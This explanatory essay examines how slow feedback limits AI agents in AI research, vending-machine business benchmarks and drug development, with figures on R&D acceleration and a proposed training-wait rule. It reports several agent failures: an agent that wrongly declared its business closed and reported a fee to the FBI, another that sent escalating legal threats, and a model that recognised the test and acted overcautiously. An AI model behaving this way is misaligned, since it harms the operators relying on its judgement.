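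Agents do worst in the part of research where feedback is slowest. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models had to design new tests for AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers improve models largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This is hard to do when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as it is when choosing a new research direction. Epoch AI, a research institute, also found faster progress concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Agents may therefore be best at the steps they can already repeat quickly and worst at choosing experiments, where better judgement would save the most computing.

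Everyday research is also messier than benchmark tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published for real work inside the companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

A longer time horizon does not translate directly into faster research. One of the main researchers behind the original measurements explained in a January note for METR (2026) that estimating the speedup requires knowing how long people spend writing instructions, waiting for the AI and checking its output. Even if a better model needs half as many interventions, each one may take longer because the remaining failures are more complicated.

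METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment that measured the gain from a better model more directly. Researchers randomly gave participants either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6, and eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older model achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. These hours counted active human work, so the figure is weak evidence of how much sooner a project with long training runs would finish.

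### Faster progress at Anthropic

The strongest evidence on whole research programmes comes from Anthropic, whose computing power also kept growing. METR examined the company for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, with access to internal data and about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

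The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the estimate falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. The evidence that would narrow this range is mostly secret. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. METR reported seeing no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but outsiders cannot check its reasons.

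In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, estimates in three steps how much faster the researchers themselves must have become.

1. A model's capabilities depend on both the computing used to train it and the quality of the algorithms. If overall progress doubled because of better algorithms alone, the algorithms must have improved about two to three times as fast as before.
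2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so a gain of two to three times needs four to nine times as much labour.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Sustaining the faster pace for months therefore takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's estimate. However, people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and Cotra's estimate depends on rough assumptions. Cotra compares the effect to a researcher who experiences ten days for every day outside. On these figures, speeding up all of a researcher's work about tenfold only doubles overall progress.

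More of Anthropic's acceleration may be due to computing power for experiments. METR had ruled out growth in training computing as the explanation, but experiments use computing too. Tadepalli argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that a company has good reason to buy more chips for its researchers when they become more productive. In the model Tadepalli uses, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45, so ten times the labour makes progress 3.5 times as fast, while ten times as much of both makes it ten times as fast. Once Tadepalli allows for the extra chips, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

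### Two formulas that agree for now

Cotra and Tadepalli use what economists call a Cobb–Douglas function, in which more labour always helps, but by less and less. Under Amdahl's law, the overall speedup has a ceiling. The table compares the two, with computing held constant. The Cobb–Douglas column gives labour and computing equal weight. In the Amdahl column, faster thinking shortens 76 per cent of the work, a share chosen so that both formulas give the same result for a tenfold speedup in thinking.

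| Speedup of the researchers' work | Speedup of progress by Amdahl's law | By the Cobb–Douglas function |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 4.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.1 | 32 |

Evidence from a company whose researchers have become about ten times faster cannot show which formula will hold at 100 times. Amdahl's law assumes that each loop needs as much computing as before, whereas the Cobb–Douglas function allows researchers to replace computing with thought by running smaller, better-chosen experiments. That works as long as they can keep finding experiments that need less computing and are still informative. Even under the Cobb–Douglas function, which allows larger speedups, research labour would have to grow 62,500-fold to reach a multiplier of 250, among the highest in AI 2027, without more computing.

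Davidson reads the evidence similarly. Some economists had argued that progress depends almost entirely on whichever input grows more slowly. Computing has not accelerated, so if they were right, extra labour should have made little difference. A doubling from labour would rule out their view, but computing could still become the bottleneck later, which Davidson always considered the more plausible objection. If Tadepalli is right about the extra chips, even the evidence against the economists is weaker than it appears.

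### Better software, better chips and more chips

Agents can also relieve the shortage of computing power. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) describes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own improvement. The loops differ greatly in how long each round takes.

| What AI improves | What has to happen before the next round | Typical lag |
|---|---|---|
| Software, such as training algorithms | Companies train a new model | Weeks to months |
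| Chip design | Factories manufacture the new chips | Months |
| Chip production | Companies build factories and fill them with machines | Years |

The software loop is the fastest because a better algorithm runs on existing chips. If a new method trains an equally good model with half the computing power, researchers can also run twice as many later experiments of that kind. This helps less if they need to test ideas on ever larger models.

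An AI that thinks 100 times faster could finish a chip design much sooner, but the chips would still have to go through hundreds of manufacturing steps. Factories leave the least room for correction, because their owners have to predict years ahead which chips customers will want, and changing a half-finished building is expensive. A fast agent could review its forecast every minute but still do little to change the building. So the feedback loops that could remove the limit on computing power require planning the furthest ahead, and faster thinking shortens them the least.

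### A delay added on purpose

In the software loop, governments could also add a delay by law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), as reported by Lotz in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (30 November 2026). A company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development but wants the industry to slow down enough to manage the risks. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

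The effect would be largest if each new model could be built only with the help of the previous one and all other work stopped during the wait. The table shows how many generations of models would fit into a year in that case.

| Time to build a generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
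| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

The wait matters more as the rest of the loop gets shorter. If the rest of the loop takes 180 days, adding a 60-day wait cuts the number of loops per year by a quarter, but if it takes ten days, the same wait cuts the number by six-sevenths. However fast the agents become, a 60-day wait allows fewer than 6.1 loops a year and a 90-day wait fewer than 4.1.

Research would continue during the wait with the previous model. Using a model from the AI Futures Project, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait delays the arrival of superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126, because the older AI is only slightly behind the new one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports similar results from the AI Futures Project's own modelling.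 A wait of 60 to 90 days delays full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. These estimates are not independent, and Lifland generously assumes that the rule applies to every small improvement. A company that could release many models, each only slightly better than the last, might avoid the wait altogether.

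A delay in one part of the loop can have even less effect if work continues elsewhere. Anthropic also postponed a large training run by six weeks without stopping its other research. Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model behind the estimate somewhat understates the effect.

Critics find the proposed waits far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that only six more generations separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a decisive level of capability. Even if every day of waiting counted in full, six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

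The wait would also give people time to correct mistakes before AI systems build on them. Suppose a new model has a hidden flaw that testers need 50 days to find, and each generation takes ten days to build. Without a wait, the company could build five more generations with the flawed model's help before testers found the flaw. With a 60-day wait, testers would find it before the model had helped build any successor, so the company would have only one model to repair.

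## Running a small business: results that arrive after many more decisions

A researcher waiting for a training run can usually put off the decisions that depend on it, but a shopkeeper waiting for a delivery still has to set prices, answer customers and order other goods. The shopkeeper therefore makes many more decisions before finding out whether the first was a good one. Since 2025, researchers have tested AI agents on this kind of work, mostly by putting them in charge of vending machines. The individual tasks are easy, but the agent has to keep track of results that arrive days or months later.

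### Acting on a delivery that has not arrived

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine with a $2 daily fee. The agent searched for wholesalers, ordered by email, waited a few days for the goods and told a helper program, which stood in for human staff, to stock the machine. Each action advanced the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours, and the agent could skip to the next morning. Sales depended on price, weekday, season, weather and chance. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock.

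Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But Sonnet's worst run ended at $476 with no sales, and every model had runs that went badly wrong.

They usually went wrong in the same way. The supplier confirmed an order with an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent told its helper to stock the machine. Sometimes the goods did not arrive until later that day, so the helper reported an error. The agent only had to wait for the arrival email or check the storeroom again, but it tried to solve a problem that did not exist. In one run of only about 18 simulated days, Sonnet declared the business closed, and when the daily fee continued, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storeroom once, too early, and decided that the supplier had cheated it. It then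 sent daily legal threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.

In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered from the same mistake after hundreds of useless messages, when it noticed that the arrival email was dated after its failed attempt to stock the machine.

In these failures, the agents treated late results as bad ones. Lack of memory does not explain the failures. Backlund and Petersson found almost no correlation between the day an agent's memory filled up and the day it stopped selling, and in a test with one small model, agents with more memory did worse. Thinking faster would not have helped either, since the information the agents needed did not exist until the goods arrived.

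### The newest models

*Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, the company Backlund and Petersson founded, extends the test to a full year and makes it harder. Suppliers may try to cheat the agent, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. Agents also get better tools for notes and reminders. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year.

The table combines scores from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) with two reported by the Chinese outlet 新智元 in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (November 2026).

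| Model | Average balance after a simulated year, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

Andon Labs reports that the best models work at a steady rate all year, with no sign of the decline that ended many of the earlier runs. They also buy stock cheaply by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 a year, nearly four times Gemini's result, although nobody seems to have tested a person over the whole year.

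Fable 5.2 came twelfth, although it is among the most capable models on most other tests. 新智元 reports that it recognised the test and recalled the paper about it. It treated bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers as possible traps. It placed only small orders, which did not qualify for wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly, paying 40 per cent more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs considers this caution only part of the explanation. Still, the argument for speed favours small, frequent orders because each one is easy to correct, and here those orders lost the agent its bulk discount.

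### Twenty machines and a simple rule

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts one agent in charge of 20 simulated machines in factories, offices, shops, campuses and housing blocks for 180 days. It bases customer demand on six months of real sales records. The agent starts with 40,000 yuan and chooses from 1,372 products, which normally take three days to reach a shared warehouse. Staff must visit a machine to stock it from the warehouse, which costs 35 yuan per machine per day. Products expire 30 or 90 days after they reach the warehouse.

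For comparison, the researchers wrote a program that follows fixed rules. It estimates demand from the last 30 days of sales, restocks each machine once a week, and subtracts goods already on order before it orders more. The program finished with 211,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol beat it with an average of 309,000, but the other four models ended with 92,000 to 148,000.

Several of the failures came from acting too often or losing track of orders in transit. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sent staff to a campus machine on two consecutive days, although the machine had earned only 5 yuan of gross profit in between, and the second visit added four items. Kimi K3 once tried to restock seven sites while an order was in transit, and the simulator rejected all 49 of its instructions because the warehouse did not have enough of those products. In another run, Kimi kept reordering the same bundle of 21 products. It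 bought 80 more units of one product when the warehouse already had 2,158.

The agents also showed little sign of learning from experience. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly late in the run than near the start. Shi and colleagues caution that the season and the state of the stock had also changed, so the comparison does not prove that the agents failed to learn.

### Shops with real customers

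In a real shop, the agent also deals with people who want something from it. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the company and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because Anthropic employees talked Claude into selling them tungsten cubes far below cost. Futurism reports that in a similar trial at a newspaper's office, an agent with $1,000 ruined the business with purchases that included a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

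The second phase of Project Vend was profitable, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, though the agent still ran into legal problems and customers could still manipulate it. Anthropic had changed both the model and the tools, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

### How many decisions are waiting for a result

Suppose an agent makes *k* decisions a day and sees the result of each one *D* days later. At any moment it has about

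outstanding decisions = *k* × *D*

whose results it has not seen. GPT-6.1 Sol used its tools about 22 times a day in AutoVend, so it took about 66 further actions between placing an order and receiving it. At one decision a second, the number would be about 259,000.

An agent that forgets its outstanding decisions can do a lot of damage before their results arrive. Suppose a machine sells ten drinks a day and deliveries take three days, so it needs 30 drinks to last until the next delivery. A manager who checks the empty storeroom once a day and orders 30 drinks each time will have ordered 90 before the first delivery arrives, while an agent that does the same every hour will have ordered 2,160. The agent can avoid this by recording its orders and subtracting those still outstanding from the amount it needs, as AutoVend's simple rule does and as controllers do in physical systems when measurements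 arrive late.

With such a record, the need for foresight depends on two intervals:

effective horizon = time until the next review + delivery time

A manager who reviews the stock weekly has to predict ten days of sales, because an order placed today must last until the next order arrives. An agent that reviews it continuously has to predict only the three days that delivery takes. A faster agent would still have to predict those three days.

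Thinking takes up little of this time even now. Andon Labs reports that a model writes 60 to 100 million tokens in a simulated year. At the 64 tokens a second that Tang and colleagues treat as typical, that takes 11 to 18 days. Even if a real shop stopped all other work while its agent wrote this much, thinking would take up at most 5 per cent of the year.

### When each decision matters less

A 30-day plan involves 30 decisions at one a day, or about 2.6 million at one a second. The stakes for the month are the same either way, so at the faster pace the average decision matters far less, and it is harder to tell which decisions helped.

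Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019) study this problem in *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization*. In Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, the program estimates the total reward it would collect if it took each available action and acted well afterward. It then picks the action with the highest estimate.

If a machine will earn $5,000 over the rest of the year at good prices and $5 a day less at a bad price, an agent that sets prices daily has to distinguish $5,000 from $4,995. If it sets them every second, one step at the bad price loses about six thousandths of a cent, so the agent has to distinguish $5,000 from $4,999.99994. Ordinary errors in its estimates hide that difference. Tallec and colleagues prove that the difference shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter, and they found that standard programs did worse with very short steps on simulated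 tasks such as balancing a pendulum.

They also found a remedy, a program that learns the difference in value between actions directly and divides it by the length of the step, which gives $5 a day however short the steps are. The program also keeps each random experiment going for a while, because choices that change at random every instant cancel out. It learned about equally well at long and short steps, so short steps hinder particular learning methods rather than learning in general.

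Agents built on language models instead learn to run a shop by reading their sales records and reasoning about them. But they also need evidence, and a price that lasts one second provides almost none, because a machine that sells 30 items a day makes a sale every 48 minutes on average.

### The price of late feedback

In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) work out how much delayed feedback increases the regret of an agent that is learning which of several options is best. Regret is the reward the agent loses compared with choosing the best single option from the start. The effect of delay depends on the kind of environment the agent is in.

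In a stable random environment, each option has a fixed average reward, as when customers' tastes stay the same. Delay then adds to the regret because the agent makes some poor choices while it waits for the first results, about as many as there are outstanding decisions. But it needs no more evidence than it would without the delay.

In an adversarial environment, rewards can change in any way, as if an opponent had chosen them to defeat the agent. Evidence about the past may then be out of date when it arrives. Joulani and colleagues handle a delay of *d* decisions by running *d* + 1 copies of a learning program in turn, so that each copy sees its last result before it has to choose again. But each copy gets only a fraction of the evidence. If one program without delay has a regret of about √*n* after *n* decisions, the copies together have

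(*d* + 1) × √(*n*/(*d* + 1)) = √((*d* + 1)*n*)

Over 10,000 decisions, when each result arrives 99 decisions late, regret rises from about 100 to about 200 in the stable environment and to about 1,000 in the adversarial one.

A faster agent has more decisions awaiting results, but each one controls less money. The table shows the combined effect over a year of trading when results arrive four days late. It gives regret as a multiple of the most an agent could lose in one day, ignoring constant factors.

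| Decisions per day | No delay | Four-day delay, stable | Four-day delay, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 23 | 43 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 38 |

The figures overstate how well the fast agent does, because they are calculated as if every decision brought fresh evidence. Even under that assumption, speed cannot reduce the regret below about four days' worth in the stable environment or 38 days' worth in the adversarial one. Deciding more often doesn't hurt an agent that uses the right method, but the delay soon cancels most of the benefit, especially in the adversarial environment.

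Real suppliers and competitors fall between the two environments. In an arena version of Vending-Bench 2, three agents run machines at the same location, where they may start price wars. GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 each earned less in the arena than alone. The agents also had to share customers, so how much of the drop came from learning being harder can't be determined from Andon Labs' scores.

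### Errors that accumulate

More steps also mean more chances to make a mistake. If each step has a chance *e* of a fatal error, and the errors are independent, the chance of completing *N* steps is

(1 − *e*)ᴺ

An agent that makes one fatal error per thousand steps on average has a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps, but less than a 1 per cent chance of completing 5,000. At one decision a second, a month contains 2.6 million steps. To have an even chance of completing them all, the agent would have to average no more than one fatal error in about 3.7 million steps.

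The formula changes if the agent can notice and repair its errors. If it repairs 99 per cent of them before they do lasting harm, the chance of completing 5,000 steps rises from under 1 per cent to 95 per cent. Vending-Bench 2 suggests that agents often repair their errors, or at least that many errors are harmless. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and Andon Labs remarks that models misremember prices all the time, yet the best ones make money all year. A wrong price loses a few sales and can be changed the next day. A false belief that a business has closed is much more serious because the agent stops looking for evidence against it.

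The philosopher Toby Ord applied a version of this formula to METR's early measurements of AI agents in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He found that the data fit fairly well with a constant chance of failure for every minute a person would need for the task, which gives each agent a half-life. An agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks should succeed a quarter of the time on two-hour tasks and about 6 per cent of the time on four-hour ones. It should reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of up to about 19 minutes, and 99 per cent only on tasks of less than a minute. A simple explanation may be that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, each of which the agent must get right.

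The exact shape of the curve is doubtful. A constant failure rate would make the 50 per cent horizon 3.1 times as long as the 80 per cent one, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) gives the ratio as roughly four. Fithian's later reanalysis is a bigger problem for the constant-rate model. Under that model, an agent with a half-life of one hour should complete about 98 per cent of two-minute tasks but only 71 per cent of 30-minute ones, yet Fithian found tasks of these lengths almost equally hard for AI.

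Other research gives reason to doubt that errors are independent. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues gave models a long series of trivial steps and supplied the plan and all the necessary facts. Models made more errors when the record of earlier steps contained errors, much as one failed delivery led to hundreds of useless messages in Vending-Bench. Models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem. So accumulated error is a serious limit for an agent that cannot recognise its mistakes, but a half-life measured on one generation of models is a poor predictor of the next generation's.

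A faster agent does not automatically fail sooner, either. Ord's model measures the length of a task in human working time, not in the number of steps the agent takes. Additional steps add risk if they are new commitments, such as orders, but reduce it if they are checks. For example, an agent that looks in the storeroom every hour will find a delivery on the day it arrives.

### Waiting and grouping decisions

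A fast agent doesn't have to act as often as it can. It can check stock every minute and still order once a week, or hold a price for two weeks and treat that as one decision. This answers most objections about step counts. A 30-day plan with one price change a week has about four pricing decisions, however quickly the agent thinks, and each price stays in place long enough to have a visible effect.

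In AutoVend, a simple rule that restocks the machines once a week earned more than four of the five models. Restocking all 20 machines costs 700 yuan, so doing it every working day instead would raise the weekly cost to 3,500 yuan.

Grouping has a drawback, though, because an agent that changes its price once a fortnight makes no more price corrections than a person would. It keeps its advantage in work with short feedback loops, such as comparing hundreds of suppliers or answering every email at once, but loses it where results are slow. It must also stop waiting at the right time. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee, one model got stuck skipping from day to day instead of trying to sell anything.

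### Good sales and bad business

A shop's profit becomes clear only after it has paid for stock, visits, refunds and expired goods, but its sales are visible every day. An agent could therefore use sales as an early signal and keep correcting quickly, adjusting prices each day to raise sales.

Suppose an agent buys 100 drinks at $1 each and sells them for 80 cents. It sells 20 a day, and its bank balance rises by $16 every day for five days. It then has $80 but needs $100 to refill the machine. Every daily report was encouraging because the agent had paid for the drinks before the reports began.

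Similarly, in the original Vending-Bench, GPT-4o mini sold 473 items per run on average, compared with the human player's 344. But the model set its prices too low and gained only $82, while the person gained $344.

The first results from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AI agents start real businesses from their own ideas, suggest the same. In December 2026, all 15 businesses on display were losing money. The five with sales had lost an average of $237 each, and the ten without had lost an average of $156. Santa Picked Up, which sells Santa-themed services, had made four sales and lost $177, while Exhibit Volume had made none and lost $18. These figures are very early, and a business that spends more at the start may do better later, but so far the number of sales has been a poor guide to which businesses lost the least.

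Other quick measures have similar faults. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest waste of any model in AutoVend, losing only 0.16 per cent of its stock, but its machines stood completely empty a quarter of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol wasted almost four times as large a share of its stock and finished with three times the assets.

A better early signal would be each item's selling price minus its wholesale cost and its expected share of the costs of visits, refunds and spoilage. An agent can calculate this within seconds of a sale. But it has to predict the last three costs, which again takes some foresight, and it can check those predictions only when the actual bills arrive. Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they use a quick measurement in place of patients' survival. In AutoVend, an agent that orders too much of a long-lasting product may see the loss only when the stock expires after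 90 days, so it can learn from at most two such mistakes in a 180-day run.

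## Drug development: waiting for cells, patients and regulators

A drug company that chooses the wrong way to attack a disease may not find out for five years or more, because cells have to grow, patients have to take the drug and regulators have to examine the results. A shopkeeper who orders too much of a product that keeps for 90 days finds out within about three months. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics, where an AI can often check a candidate answer at once and at negligible cost. Biomedical tests are slow and expensive, and each one settles only part of the question.

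### Eleven years for one drug

Rentosertib is an experimental drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis, and existing drugs only slow the decline. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target (the molecule it acts on in the body) and to design the drug. According to the company's *Novel Molecules From Generative AI to Phase II* (2024), its software analysed data on scarred tissue along with papers, patents and trial records, and ranked an enzyme called TNIK first. Earlier research had linked TNIK to scarring indirectly, but nobody had pursued it as a target for this disease. A second program proposed molecules that would block the enzyme. Chemists made and tested fewer than 80 before the company chose one in February 2021.

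A new drug then goes through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 tests its safety, usually in healthy volunteers. In Phase 2, researchers look for a suitable dose and early signs of benefit in patients. Phase 3 tests whether the drug works well enough for regulators to approve it. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first Phase 3 patient had received a dose. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

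The table uses dates from the company and, for the remaining stages, the plan reported in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026).

| Stage | End of stage | Months | Did AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target and designing the drug | February 2021 | 18 | Yes, from a usual 30 to 48 |
| Animal safety tests and permission for human trials | November 2021 | 9 | No clear sign |
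| Trials in healthy volunteers | April 2023 | 17 | No clear sign |
| Phase 2a, a small trial in patients | August 2024 | 16 | No clear sign |
| Analysis, planning and preparation for Phase 3 | September 2026 | 25 | No clear sign |
| Finding the Phase 3 patients | November 2028 (planned) | 26 | Not in the plan |
| Treating the last patients and analysing the results | December 2029 (planned) | 13 | Not in the plan |
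| Preparing the application | March 2030 (planned) | 3 | Perhaps slightly |
| Regulators' review | September 2030 (planned) | 6 | Not in the plan |

The whole programme takes 133 months, or about 11 years. The first figure comes from *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024). The usual 30 to 48 months is the company's own estimate. By that estimate, AI saved 12 to 30 months, or 8 to 18 per cent of the time the programme would otherwise have taken. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that after the design stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

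If all design, planning and analysis took no time, the programme would be 47 months shorter, by a very generous estimate. That estimate removes the whole 18 months of design, the 25 months before Phase 3, the three months spent on the application and the month between the last patient's final visit and the first results. The remaining work would still take 86 months, or just over seven years, so by Amdahl's law no speed factor could make the programme more than about 1.5 times faster.

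The true saving would be smaller, because those 47 months include a lot of physical work. Ren and colleagues report that the first promising molecules blocked TNIK well but dissolved poorly, and that liver extracts broke them down too quickly. The chemists learned this from laboratory tests and had to make more molecules. If thinking took half of the 47 months, instant thinking would shorten the programme by 18 per cent, to about nine years.

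The effective horizon differs greatly between decisions. A chemist who changes a molecule can test it within weeks, but the company chose TNIK as its target about five years before the first patient trial ended and ten years before the planned Phase 3 results. Ren and colleagues warn that a badly chosen target often leads to failure in Phase 2, years later. Replacing a molecule that has already reached trials is also very expensive, because the new one has to repeat the animal tests and the trials in volunteers.

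A fast agent also cannot steer a Phase 3 trial by checking it every day. The trial is double-blind, so neither patients nor doctors know who is taking the drug, and frequent checks make a false result more likely. Suppose a useless drug has a 5 per cent chance of passing a statistical test by luck. If researchers run the test at five points during the trial and stop as soon as the drug passes, that chance rises to about 14 per cent. With 20 checks it is about 25 per cent. Researchers therefore fix the number of checks in advance and demand stronger evidence at each one.

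### A laboratory run by GPT-5

Feedback comes sooner in laboratory work. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, to a robotic laboratory in Boston. The task was to make a protein more cheaply by cell-free synthesis, which uses cells' protein-making machinery without living cells. GPT-5 chose mixtures of ingredients, the robots tested them on small plates, and GPT-5 used the results to choose the next mixtures.

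The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates in six rounds. R&D World reports that this took six months and produced about 150,000 data points. The protein cost $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the best earlier method. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the yield also rose by 27 per cent. People chose the problem and set limits on what GPT-5 could do.

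With six rounds in six months, the laboratory could correct its course once a month. A cell-free reaction takes only hours, so preparation, robot time and logistics probably took up most of each month. The laboratory made up for the slow rounds by running an average of 6,000 experiments in each. This suits a search through recipes because the experiments in a round do not depend on one another.

Experiments with living cells have a firmer limit, which is how fast the cells divide. The bacterium *E. coli* can double about every 20 minutes, so one cell can become a million in about seven hours. Many human cells need about a day to double, so the same growth takes about 20 days. Researchers can save time by using bacteria, but bacteria can't reproduce diseases such as lung scarring.

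Even a short feedback loop needs reliable measurements. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (Zhang, 2026) describes a similar project at Google, in which AI agents design molecules and robots test them. In one search, the system appeared to have found a better molecule, but a control experiment showed that the molecule did not recognise its target. The system changed its design rules and did better in the next round, so the mistake did little harm. The same mistake about a drug could go undetected until Phase 3.

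### What happened faster with the Covid-19 vaccines

The Covid-19 vaccines are the best evidence that drug development can go much faster. The table follows Moderna's vaccine from the publication of the virus's genome on 11 January 2020 to its emergency authorisation in the United States.

| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days | What took the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 11 to 13 January | 2 | Thinking |
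| Making the first batch, testing it and getting permission | to 16 March | 63 | Mostly manufacturing and laboratory work |
| First human trials and preparation for Phase 3 | to 27 July | 133 | Immune responses, manufacturing and planning |
| Phase 3, up to the application | to 30 November | 126 | Second doses, infections and follow-up |
| Regulators' review | to 18 December | 18 | Checking the evidence |

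Design took two of the 342 days, so a faster designer could have saved at most two days. Design was quick because scientists had spent years studying related viruses and already knew how to stabilise the protein that the vaccine imitates.

Most of the time saved came from starting each step before the previous one had finished. Moderna tested its vaccine on people while animal studies were still running, and began Phase 3 before Phase 2 was over. The US government paid for large-scale production before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, and several regulators examined data as it came in. Companies normally avoid this because a failure at one step wastes the money they have already spent on the next. Governments accepted that risk because each month of delay did so much harm.

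The biological waiting remained. Participants received their second dose 28 days after the first, and the US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), wanted at least half of them followed for two months after that. These periods account for nearly three of the four months of Phase 3. The trial also had to wait for participants to catch the virus. The final analysis included 196 cases of illness, 185 of them in the placebo group. Enrolling more participants would have produced those cases sooner but would not have shortened the follow-up.

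In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei says Covid-19 vaccines took nine months to reach approval, which matches the time from the first human dose, and argues that about two months should have been enough. But the two doses and the follow-up took almost three months, so approval in two would have required regulators to accept less safety data. Researchers could have avoided waiting for infections by deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers, but the first study to deliberately infect people with Covid-19, in Britain, did not begin until 2021.

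The contrast with rentosertib is greatest in recruitment. Moderna enrolled about 30,000 people in 87 days, which is more people per day than the rentosertib trial plans to enrol in 26 months. Healthy volunteers in a pandemic are much easier to find than patients with a rare disease. But if rentosertib's developers could find their 320 patients in three months and regulators could review the application in one, these savings and the generous estimate for instant thinking would together cut the programme from 133 months to 58. Almost all of the remaining time would be spent on animal tests, trials and one year of treatment.

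### Can better thinking replace slow experiments?

Amodei lists the speed of the outside world first among the factors that limit what intelligence can achieve. He imagines AI systems that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners and work 10 to 100 times faster than people. He expects them to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, but he is very sceptical that they could fit 100 years into one, because experiments take a certain amount of time and researchers must repeat them to learn what they cannot work out by logic.

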